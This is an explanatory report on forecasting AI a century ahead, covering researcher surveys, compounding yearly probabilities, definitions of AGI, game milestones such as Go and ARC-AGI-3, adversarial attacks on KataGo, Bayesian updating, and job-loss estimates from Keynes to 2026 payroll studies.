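# Forecasting artificial intelligence a century ahead

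## What a hundred-year forecast of AI claims

Forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) a century ahead means making claims about AI systems, and the societies that will live with them, for dates between roughly 2100 and 2126. AI researchers make such claims in surveys, economists make them in growth projections, and panels of experienced forecasters make them when research groups ask for probabilities. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it concerns. A forecaster with a horizon of a year or two soon learns whether she was right, but nearly everyone involved in a hundred-year forecast will be dead before its date arrives. Readers today can judge such a forecast only by its content, which is often less clear than it looks, and by the method behind it.

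### Four kinds of claim

A long-run forecast of AI can give a date, describe a state of the world, estimate the probability of an event by a deadline, or predict what will follow if another event happens first.

Date forecasts get the most attention. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences about when machines will match human abilities. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round, conducted in late 2024. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

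A state forecast describes the world at a given date, regardless of how it got there. "In 2126 machines do most of the paid work" is an example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a real one with a nearer date. The institute asked a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-range questions) and members of the public to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of historic technologies. Experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity, a "technology of the century", and a 24% chance that it will rank one step higher, with agriculture. Someone will have to judge in 2040 which of these the world resembles, and reasonable people may disagree.

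The same panel's median expert also gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means, very roughly, an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Whether panel members agree is easier to check than whether AGI exists.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that included a conditional forecast. Forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems do better than human researchers on month-long projects. The rise was presumably from the superforecasters' 8%, since 18% is lower than the experts' figure. Readers can't derive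 an overall probability from that 18% without also knowing how likely the scenario is.

Many forecasts that look unconditional contain a condition. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked for dates on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". That is a modest assumption over ten years, but over a hundred it excludes world wars, collapses and deliberate bans, so a date in the 2120s depends on it much more than a date in the 2040s.

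Cumulative probability is the chance that an event has happened at least once by a given year. Plotted against time, it gives a curve that can rise or stay level but never fall, and the median year is the year in which it reaches 50%. Grace and colleagues got three points on this curve from each respondent, fitted a smooth line through them and averaged the lines. Half the respondents named the years in which they would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years out. The median for machines that outdo people at every task was 17 years ahead among those who named years and 34 years ahead among those who gave probabilities, which suggests that respondents did not have a settled curve in mind.

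A median year is the year by which an event is given an even chance of having happened. Half of the probability lies later, and some of it may lie at "never". The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 as the median year for agreement that AGI exists, assuming such agreement comes before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so a headline that reads "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast. The panel's conditional figure for 2065 was 75%, or about 60% overall, which puts the even-odds year somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These overall figures are rough, because medians of separate answers do not strictly multiply.

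### From a yearly chance to a century

Some forecasters start from history instead of opinion. They estimate a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened in the past, from a set of past cases called the reference class. The choice of class can largely determine the forecast. A forecaster who groups AI with electricity can compare it with several other technologies, while one who groups it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions has only those two past cases to use.

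Base rates often come as a chance per year, and a century forecast needs a rule for turning that into a chance per century. Call the yearly chance f and the number of years T. The chance that the event does not happen in a given year is 1 − f. If the yearly chance stays constant and the years are independent of one another, the chance that it fails to happen in every one of T years is 1 − f multiplied by itself T times. Whatever remains is the chance that it happens at least once:

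P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it never happens in a hundred years is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or 36.6%, and the chance that it happens at least once is 63.4%. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses this example for nuclear war, without claiming that 1% is the correct figure.

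They also name the two usual mistakes. One is to add the yearly chances, which turns 1% a year into certainty after a century and an impossible 150% after a century and a half. The error is small over short periods, with five years giving 5% instead of the correct 4.9%, which may be why people still make it. The other mistake is to average the yearly chances, which puts the risk for the whole century at 1%, the same as for a single year.

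The formula also works in reverse. A constant chance of 1% a year reaches even odds after 69 years, so for a forecaster in 2026 the median year would be 2095. Small disagreements about the annual rate become large over a century. At 0.5% a year the hundred-year chance is 39%, and at 2% it is 87%. Forecasters could not quickly tell from observation which of those two rates was right, since twenty years without the event would be likely under either (90% at the lower rate and 67% at the higher).

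Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. The risk of nuclear war might plausibly stay similar from one year to the next, but the chance of building a given machine depends on what engineers built the year before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it possible that each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next advance easier. If so, the years are not independent and the yearly chance rises. A technical dead end or a ban would lower it. The formula still works with a different f for each year if one multiplies the separate chances of nothing happening, but the forecaster then has to supply a hundred numbers, each the chance of the event in that year given that it has not happened before.

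### What counts as arrival

This arithmetic doesn't help if two forecasters mean different things by the event. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) observed in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a forecast target has to be well specified and open to an unambiguous check, and that no metric then existed for progress toward human-level machine intelligence. Researchers have since proposed some metrics. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 framework that scores AI systems against a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. But Sarma and colleagues treat AGI as a family of related concepts, and this framework measures only one of them.

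In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at most work of economic value. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a much stricter definition. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

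Surveys of AI researchers use two terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, working without human help, can beat people at every task on both quality and cost. Full automation of labour is reached once it is possible to build machines that beat people at every occupation, again on both quality and cost. Respondents to both questions are told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

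In September 2026 these differences became a public dispute. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told a news conference that in a few years people might look back and date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he did not define the term, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that such announcements confuse the debate.

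Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test that gives an AI system unfamiliar game-like puzzles without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% under the standard conditions used for every company's models. The foundation that runs the test cautioned that even a perfect score in closed, rule-bound puzzles would not prove AGI. Marcus (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026) called the result impressive but made the same point, adding that no outsider yet knew how robust the ability was.

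It is unclear whether Astra meets the charter's definition of AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, and gives Astra's scores as 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating whole workflows. If "most" means more than half, the first score could support the claim that Astra qualifies and the second could count against it, though neither test measures a share of the economy's work. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the median expert's year for AGI was 2050, if AGI comes this century at all, which is 24 years after Brockman's date. The difference in definitions may not explain the whole gap, since the panel answered in April and May, before Astra came out.

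The surveys offer a cleaner comparison because both questions went to the same population of researchers in the same round. Portfolio reports median years of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labour, 56 years apart. Under the compounding formula, these medians correspond to constant yearly chances of almost 4% and a little under 1%, respectively.

The size of this gap is strange, because occupations consist largely of tasks, and a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues, who found an even wider gap in 2023, do not know what causes it. The survey stated the assumption of undisturbed science only before the HLMI question. Respondents also reached the question about full automation after thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made the difficulties more vivid. Some may also have read that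 question as asking when employers will actually replace everyone, despite the wording. This misreading is easy to make, since Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's instruction rules out. The public mostly hears the earlier date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the HLMI figures have had far wider coverage than the later ones.

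### Capability, adoption and effect

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts tend to treat as one. The first is capability, when a system that can do a task first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is adoption, when people build the system into widely used products and routines. The third is the effect on society, which begins when productivity, employment or the balance of power between states measurably changes. Computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast effects, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major impact on labour until 2045 can both be right.

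The time between the stages is uncertain. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. Software spreads faster than wiring, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the delay with electricity involved reorganising factories around it, which is a much bigger change than signing up for a chatbot.

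Ordinary expectations about AI also combine claims about what it will be able to do with claims about what would follow. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. The two groups disagreed far more about what AI will be able to do than about what that would mean for jobs. Among the staff, 91% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Yet people in both groups drew a very similar link between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment.

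A statement about 2126 usually needs all three stages to come true. For the claim that machines will do most of the paid work, a forecaster might give 90% to the machines existing by then, 80% to wide adoption if they exist, and 70% to that adoption displacing most human workers instead of giving them other things to do. The whole claim then has a probability of about 50%, although each step seems likely. A lag between a capability and its effects can also push those effects past 2126. If the lag is forty years, a capability that arrives in 2042 would show its full effects in the 2080s, but one that arrives in 2098 would not show them until about 2138.

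This report begins with news of machines winning games and threatening jobs, which prompts many of these forecasts. It then gives the reasons for and against looking so far ahead. The rest covers the surveys, base rates and models that produce the forecasts, the limits on what anyone can know in advance, the record of earlier long-range forecasts, and ways to test a century forecast before it falls due.

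## What game-playing victories show about the long run

Games provide some of the few clear tests of AI forecasts, because a forecaster who names a date for a machine champion has said exactly what must happen, and the match has a winner. The best-known forecasts about chess and the board game Go both missed by decades, one too early and the other too late.

### The chess forecast and the Go forecast

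Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the chess forecast. Simon (1998) recalled in an email that they presented it at a 1957 meeting of operations researchers and published it the next year. The forecast, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), was that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", and a computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They based this on the speed of research and on existing programs, one of which played fair checkers while several others played rudimentary chess. The computer champion came forty years after the forecast, in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games, as Wei recounts in *Notch one more for computers*.

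Two months later, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, told The New York Times, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and added that it might take even longer (*To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, 1997). In March 2016, less than nineteen years later, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

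Hut's view had good arguments behind it. Deep Blue won mainly by searching through enormous numbers of continuations. A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each turn and a Go player about 200, so after four moves there are 1.5 million possible sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. The New York Times calculated that a machine with Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second would need a year and a half for a single Go move, even after discarding most of the possibilities. The search would not have helped much anyway, because nobody knew how to write a formula for estimating who is ahead in Go, whereas a chess program can add up the value of the pieces. In August 1998 one of the strongest programs, The Many Faces of Go, played a game with a head start of 29 stones. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* presents this game as a severe test of what programs could do.

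These arguments showed that Deep Blue's method would fail at Go, and nobody ever won at Go that way. The forecast of a century also required assuming that no better method would turn up. Simon and Newell instead assumed that early progress would continue at the same pace. The two forecasts were wrong by similar ratios, since chess took four times as long as forecast and Go took less than a fifth as long. A forecaster who responded to the chess error by pushing every date back would have done worse on Go.

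Two famous misses can't establish an average error, partly because forecasts become famous by missing. Hut also gave no probability, and "may be" allows almost any outcome. The two misses do support putting a wide range around any date that depends on a method nobody has invented yet, though the range can narrow later. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, before AlphaGo the program Crazy Stone played Franz-Jozef Dickhut without a handicap and won the first game, though it lost the match. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Anyone who had kept revising the 1997 forecast would have abandoned the hundred-year estimate well before AlphaGo played Lee.

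### Why games fall early

Self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, was the method that eventually worked. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, learns this way, much as AlphaGo's successors did. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses both to look ahead along the promising lines, and usually finds a better move than the network alone would choose. The program plays both sides this way to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to what the search chose and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result. The improved network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

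Each step depends on some property of the game. Looking ahead requires exact rules, because the program has to compute the position that follows each move. As Epstein, a computer scientist at Hunter College, put it, unambiguous rules make playing to win a well-defined problem. The training step requires a clear score. Playing millions of games is practical only because a simulated game takes nothing but computing time and losing one does no harm. And since the opponent is a copy of the program, it is always available and always about equally strong, so the program can keep learning from it.

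This process can take a program beyond its human teachers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects examples, including AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee, which went against centuries of accepted practice, and the oversized bets that the poker program Libratus used to beat champions in 2017. Human players later studied such moves.

Within days of the match, *What AlphaGo's Win Means for Your Job* (Yu and Cianciolo, 2016) argued that expert pattern recognition, such as a specialist's near-instant diagnosis, would be among the first human advantages to disappear. But medicine has few of the properties that made Go learnable. No one has a complete set of rules for how the body works, and the correct diagnosis may become clear only months later, or never. A doctor also can't try a million treatments on the same patient to see which works. AlphaGo's win was therefore weak evidence that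 machines would soon diagnose disease, though these differences don't show that machines can't.

Reinforcement learning carried over from games to tasks where a reliable check could replace the game's score. In this method, a program tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward can come from matching the known answer to a mathematics problem or from writing code that passes a set of tests. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of AI, describes a loop in which a model invents new problems of a given kind, attempts them, keeps the solutions that a checker confirms, and trains on the reasoning that led to them. The loop can run through millions of problems without an opponent.

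According to the foundation, this kind of automation works wherever the underlying model already knows enough about a field and answers can be checked exactly. Coding agents were the main commercial result by early 2026. In mathematics, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks. If that result counts as an important new theorem, it is the kind of achievement Simon and Newell expected by 1967. However, there is no agreed test for "important", and others might date the event earlier.

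Even in these fields, the check covers only part of the job. Tests can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification was worth writing. AI victories are therefore a biased sample of human work, drawn heavily from tasks whose results are easy to check. Forecasts that extend the pace of those victories to everything people do will probably give dates that are too early, unless researchers find ways for AI to learn from slow and disputed feedback too.

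### Superhuman programs that lose to strange play

A record score can also be misleading within the game itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. The first version won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The researchers then blocked that trick and repeated the training.

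The new attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting that, in the researchers' judgment, made KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions before every move, which takes over an hour a move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture.

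The attacker loses to amateur Go players. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

Repairs have only partly worked. KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, after which the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then retrained the attacker and brought its win rate back to 92%, using 8% of the computation used for the defence. They also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker beat the final defender in 81% of games, although that defender was harder to beat when it searched more deeply. A third defence, which used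 a different type of neural network, also failed.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself seldom sees positions that neither copy would create, so it can keep misjudging them through millions of games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) offers some support from outside Go. It reports experiments that removed options from programs that had learned small games by self-play, mostly versions of poker. In the largest poker version, removing carefully chosen options had 4.8 times the effect of removing options at random. This is a weaker test than the Go experiments because it changes what the player may do, whereas the Go attacker won using only legal moves.

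KataGo is strong at Go despite this flaw. Players had used it for years without anyone exploiting the ring, and the researchers needed substantial computing power to find it. But KataGo's superhuman rating describes results against ordinary opponents, so a forecaster can't infer from it that the program has mastered every position on the board, let alone anything beyond Go. The experiments also don't show that such gaps will last, since a flaw that survived until 2024 is little evidence about programs in 2126.

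### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the test at the centre of the September dispute over GPT-6 Astra, removes much of what made Go easy to learn. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The rules are exact, but the player has to work them out, including what counts as winning. Official scores come from games that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps private, so a model can't practise on them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two people solved completely the first time they saw them.

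The score rewards efficient learning. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the AI system used, then squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system earns 25% for that level, and if it needs 100, it earns 1%. Later levels count for more. A low score can mean that a system failed to finish levels or that it used many more actions than a person would.

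In March 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 3 September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra with the standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls what input it receives, what information it keeps between moves and which tools it can use. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes.

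The harness behind the 99.9% score keeps the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness. The Next Web, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison changes both the model and the harness, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the model. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

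OpenAI has a reasonable case for using its own harness. It argues that tests should use the settings its customers use, and in July it found that turning on the same two memory features raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. So the 99.9% score is a fair measurement of what Astra can do with OpenAI's memory tools, but it can't be the end point of a trend that began at 0.50%, because the March models had no such tools.

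Even the like-for-like rise may overstate how much ability grew. For *DiG-bench* (2026), researchers rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model whose preview version scored 0.40% on the official test in March, cleared every level of all five. The text versions couldn't reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly, and the public games are easier than the private ones, but the result suggests that the grid format kept the model from using some of its ability. The ARC Prize Foundation doubts that seeing the grid was the obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers gave it a hand-built harness without changing the format. With the same harness, it stayed at 0% on another game. Under either explanation, models already had some of the skill needed for some of the games in March, and the official score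 barely reflected it.

Results on the public games call for more caution. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on all 25, but warns that the models may have seen those games during training.

### How much a milestone should move a forecast

However remarkable a game-playing victory is, it helps a forecaster choose between two views of the future only if it was more probable beforehand under one than under the other. If it was much more probable under one view, it is evidence for that view.

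Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Odds compare the probability of one view with that of another, and the rule for updating them is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the victory under view A ÷ probability of the victory under view B)

Suppose AI's future is either a fast world, in which general methods keep arriving quickly, or a slow world, in which each new ability takes long separate work. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a forecaster gives the fast world 20% and the slow world 80%, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks a machine has a 30% chance of winning some difficult contest this year in the fast world and a 10% chance in the slow one. The machine wins. Since 30% is three times 10%, the odds triple to 3 to 4, and her probability for the fast world rises from 20% to about 43%.

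She must also update if the machine doesn't win. The chance of no victory was 70% in the fast world and 90% in the slow one, so a year without a win lowers her probability of the fast world from 20% to about 16%. Newspapers rarely report such years, so readers who update only on headlines will become more confident in the fast world whether or not they live in it.

A 43% chance of the fast world is a major change for near-term forecasts, but it matters much less for 2126. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she wants the probability that machines will be able to do every job by a given date.

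| Date | Probability in fast world | Probability in slow world | Forecast before the victory | Forecast after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 60% | 5% | 16% | 29% |
| 2126 | 95% | 80% | 83% | 86% |

Each forecast is an average of the two worlds, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The victory nearly doubles her forecast for 2040 but adds only three percentage points to her forecast for 2126, because the two worlds differ mainly in speed and a century gives even the slow one time to catch up. More victories would add little to the century forecast. Three independent ones, each tripling the odds of the fast world, would raise that world's probability to 87% and the century forecast to only 93%. Evidence about which world is the real one can't push that forecast above 95%, the figure for the fast world.

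Real victories are seldom independent in this sense. If one new training method produces records in Go, chess and poker, the forecaster has learned about one method and should not triple the odds three times. She also has to choose the right event to update on. A particular program winning a particular contest may be unlikely in the slow world, but with dozens of tests running, some record will fall almost every year in either world, so the news that AI has beaten another benchmark has a likelihood ratio close to one.

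By this standard, Deep Blue's win should have changed the minds of few people who had followed computer chess, because people with almost any view of AI expected faster machines to search deeper. AlphaGo's win was more informative, at least for those who shared Hut's view. They had thought a victory within twenty years unlikely, and it came from a method that learned its judgement instead of having programmers write it in. The New York Times had gone further in 1997, writing that a computer victory at Go would be a sign of AI becoming truly as good as human intelligence, but AlphaGo met that condition while being able to play only Go.

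Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even on the games they solved. But with the memory-preserving harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Forecasts that relied on this human advantage to keep machines behind for decades need revising. The result is much weaker evidence about work with open-ended goals.

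In forecasts for 2126, the larger uncertainty is often whether something will prevent the outcome entirely, such as a lasting worldwide ban or a collapse that ends advanced research. A win at a puzzle game this year is about equally likely whether or not such an event happens in 2070, so it gives almost no reason to change that part of the forecast. If the win frightens enough people, it might slightly raise the chance of a ban.

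## What job-loss figures show about the long run

News about jobs prompts long-run forecasts as often as news about games does. In a famous example, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes asked what economic life would be like a hundred years later, a date now only a few years away.

### Keynes's forecast for 2030

Keynes predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a century, which means growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He reasoned from compound growth, supposing that capital might increase by 2% a year and technical efficiency by more than 1%. Output per person in the United States and Britain has since grown by a multiple within his range. His forecast was good for someone writing at the start of the Depression, when many people thought growth had ended. But the range is wide, and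 he didn't need to know which machines people would invent.

Keynes did much worse on working hours. He thought people would share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. The average full-time week in the United States fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, after which the decline largely stopped.

Keynes's two predictions were much harder to fulfil together than separately. For people to become four to eight times richer while cutting their working week from 47 hours to 15, each hour of work would have to produce 12.5 to 25 times as much. That requires productivity growth of 2.6% to 3.3% a year for a century, if the same share of the population works. With slower growth, people could have much more income or much more free time, but not both on the scale he described.

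Keynes himself supplied one explanation for why people kept working. He divided human needs into absolute ones, such as food, and relative ones, which people feel only because they want to be ahead of others. He admitted that relative needs might have no limit, but he seems to have underestimated how much people would work to meet them. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* instead blames unequal distribution, because the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. This could explain why people on ordinary pay didn't cut their hours, but not why so few people who could afford a fifteen-hour week choose one.

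Keynes expected mankind to solve "the economic problem" within a century if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years after he wrote this, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled. His defenders can say that his forecast of a fifteen-hour week was never fairly tested, and defenders of almost any conditional forecast over a century will be able to make the same excuse.

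The essay also popularised the term "technological unemployment", which Keynes defined as unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary. Most job-loss figures measure how fast people save labour, but not how fast they find new uses for it.

### The 47% estimate

The best-known modern figure is Frey and Osborne's estimate, in *The Future of Employment* (2013), that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. They started with a government database of 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 they were most confident about and labelled each one 1 if existing technology could do every task in the job, given enough data, and 0 otherwise.

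They then took nine ratings from the database for things machines found difficult, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A classifier, which is a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, learned how these ratings were related to the 70 labels. It gave every occupation a score f, with higher scores for jobs that looked easier to automate, and turned the score into a probability:

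P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70%. High-risk occupations employed 47% of American workers, medium-risk occupations employed 19%, and low-risk ones 33%.

The classifier was trained on half the labels and tested on the other half, a hundred times with different halves. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern. But because the test only compared the experts' opinions with each other, it couldn't show whether they were right about what machines would soon do.

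The forecast also lacks a firm date. Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear. They could still say the jobs were automatable even if employers had automated none of them by 2033.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeepers a 98% risk of automation, but only 24% of American bookkeepers did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, whose risk Frey and Osborne put at 92%, the share was 4%.

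Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which workers in 21 countries described what they did at work. They estimated how American workers' tasks were related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then used that relationship to give each worker a separate probability. Only 9% of American workers were above the 70% line. The average across the 21 countries was also 9%, with Korea lowest at 6% and Austria highest at 12%. *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected*, a summary from their own institute, ZEW, gives the estimate a time frame of two decades.

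The 9% estimate is a useful correction, but it isn't independent of Frey and Osborne's 47%, because it uses their probabilities as inputs. Part of the drop may also come from the statistical method, which moved workers towards the middle of the risk scale and left fewer with very high or very low risks. When the threshold for high risk is fixed at 70%, any method that does this will count fewer jobs as high-risk, whether or not the jobs are safer.

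Employment grew from 2012 to 2019 in all 21 countries that researchers followed. It grew by 6% in jobs rated at high risk of automation and by 18% in jobs rated at low risk. The ratings were thus somewhat useful for ranking jobs by employment growth, although even the high-risk group didn't shrink overall.

The ranking has held up poorly. Frey and Osborne expected automation to hit low-paid and less educated workers, and argued that truck driving would soon be automated, but most trucks still have drivers. They thought creative work, including that of mathematicians, was safe for the time being, yet AI systems now settle open problems in mathematics. Current measures rank much graduate work among the most exposed to AI, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce that is more than 35% graduates.

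### What payroll records show in 2026

Researchers can now use employment records instead of relying on experts' guesses about what machines might do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect.

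Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had grown as fast as in the others, an index starting at 100 would have reached about 110. It fell to about 89, which is 19% below 110. The widely quoted 19% is therefore the employment gap between young workers in the exposed jobs and those in the others, and only about half of it is an actual decline.

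Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample rose by 6%. Firms were hiring fewer young people, but there is no sign that they were dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks outright, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google attributed the study's first results, published in 2025, to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed. The gap in young people's employment growth was 17.9 percentage points before adjustment and 17.8 after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Adjusting for remote work, which another research team considers a large part of the explanation, reduced the gap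 only to 15.2 points.

Education made a much larger difference. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the gap to 9.1 points, and adjusting for all three factors cut it to 8.0, which could be due to chance. It is unclear what this means. The adjustment for education may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches. It may also remove the effect of something else that happened to educated workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

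The firms in the ADP payroll data may not represent the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. The evidence for a decline in entry-level hiring in white-collar industries is therefore stronger than the evidence for a national gap of 19%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused either.

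In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young people has fallen, but exposure to AI makes little difference. The difference by exposure is clearer in occupations with few graduates, where it extends to workers as old as 30. Some of the difficulty recent graduates face may therefore have other causes, and AI may also be affecting young people who never went to university. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain.

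*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), a Danish study, found that chatbots saved users an average of 3% of their time but had no effect on earnings or recorded hours. The study linked employment records to surveys from late 2023 and 2024 that covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. It used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how one group's outcomes change over time with how a comparison group's change. A newer version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch.

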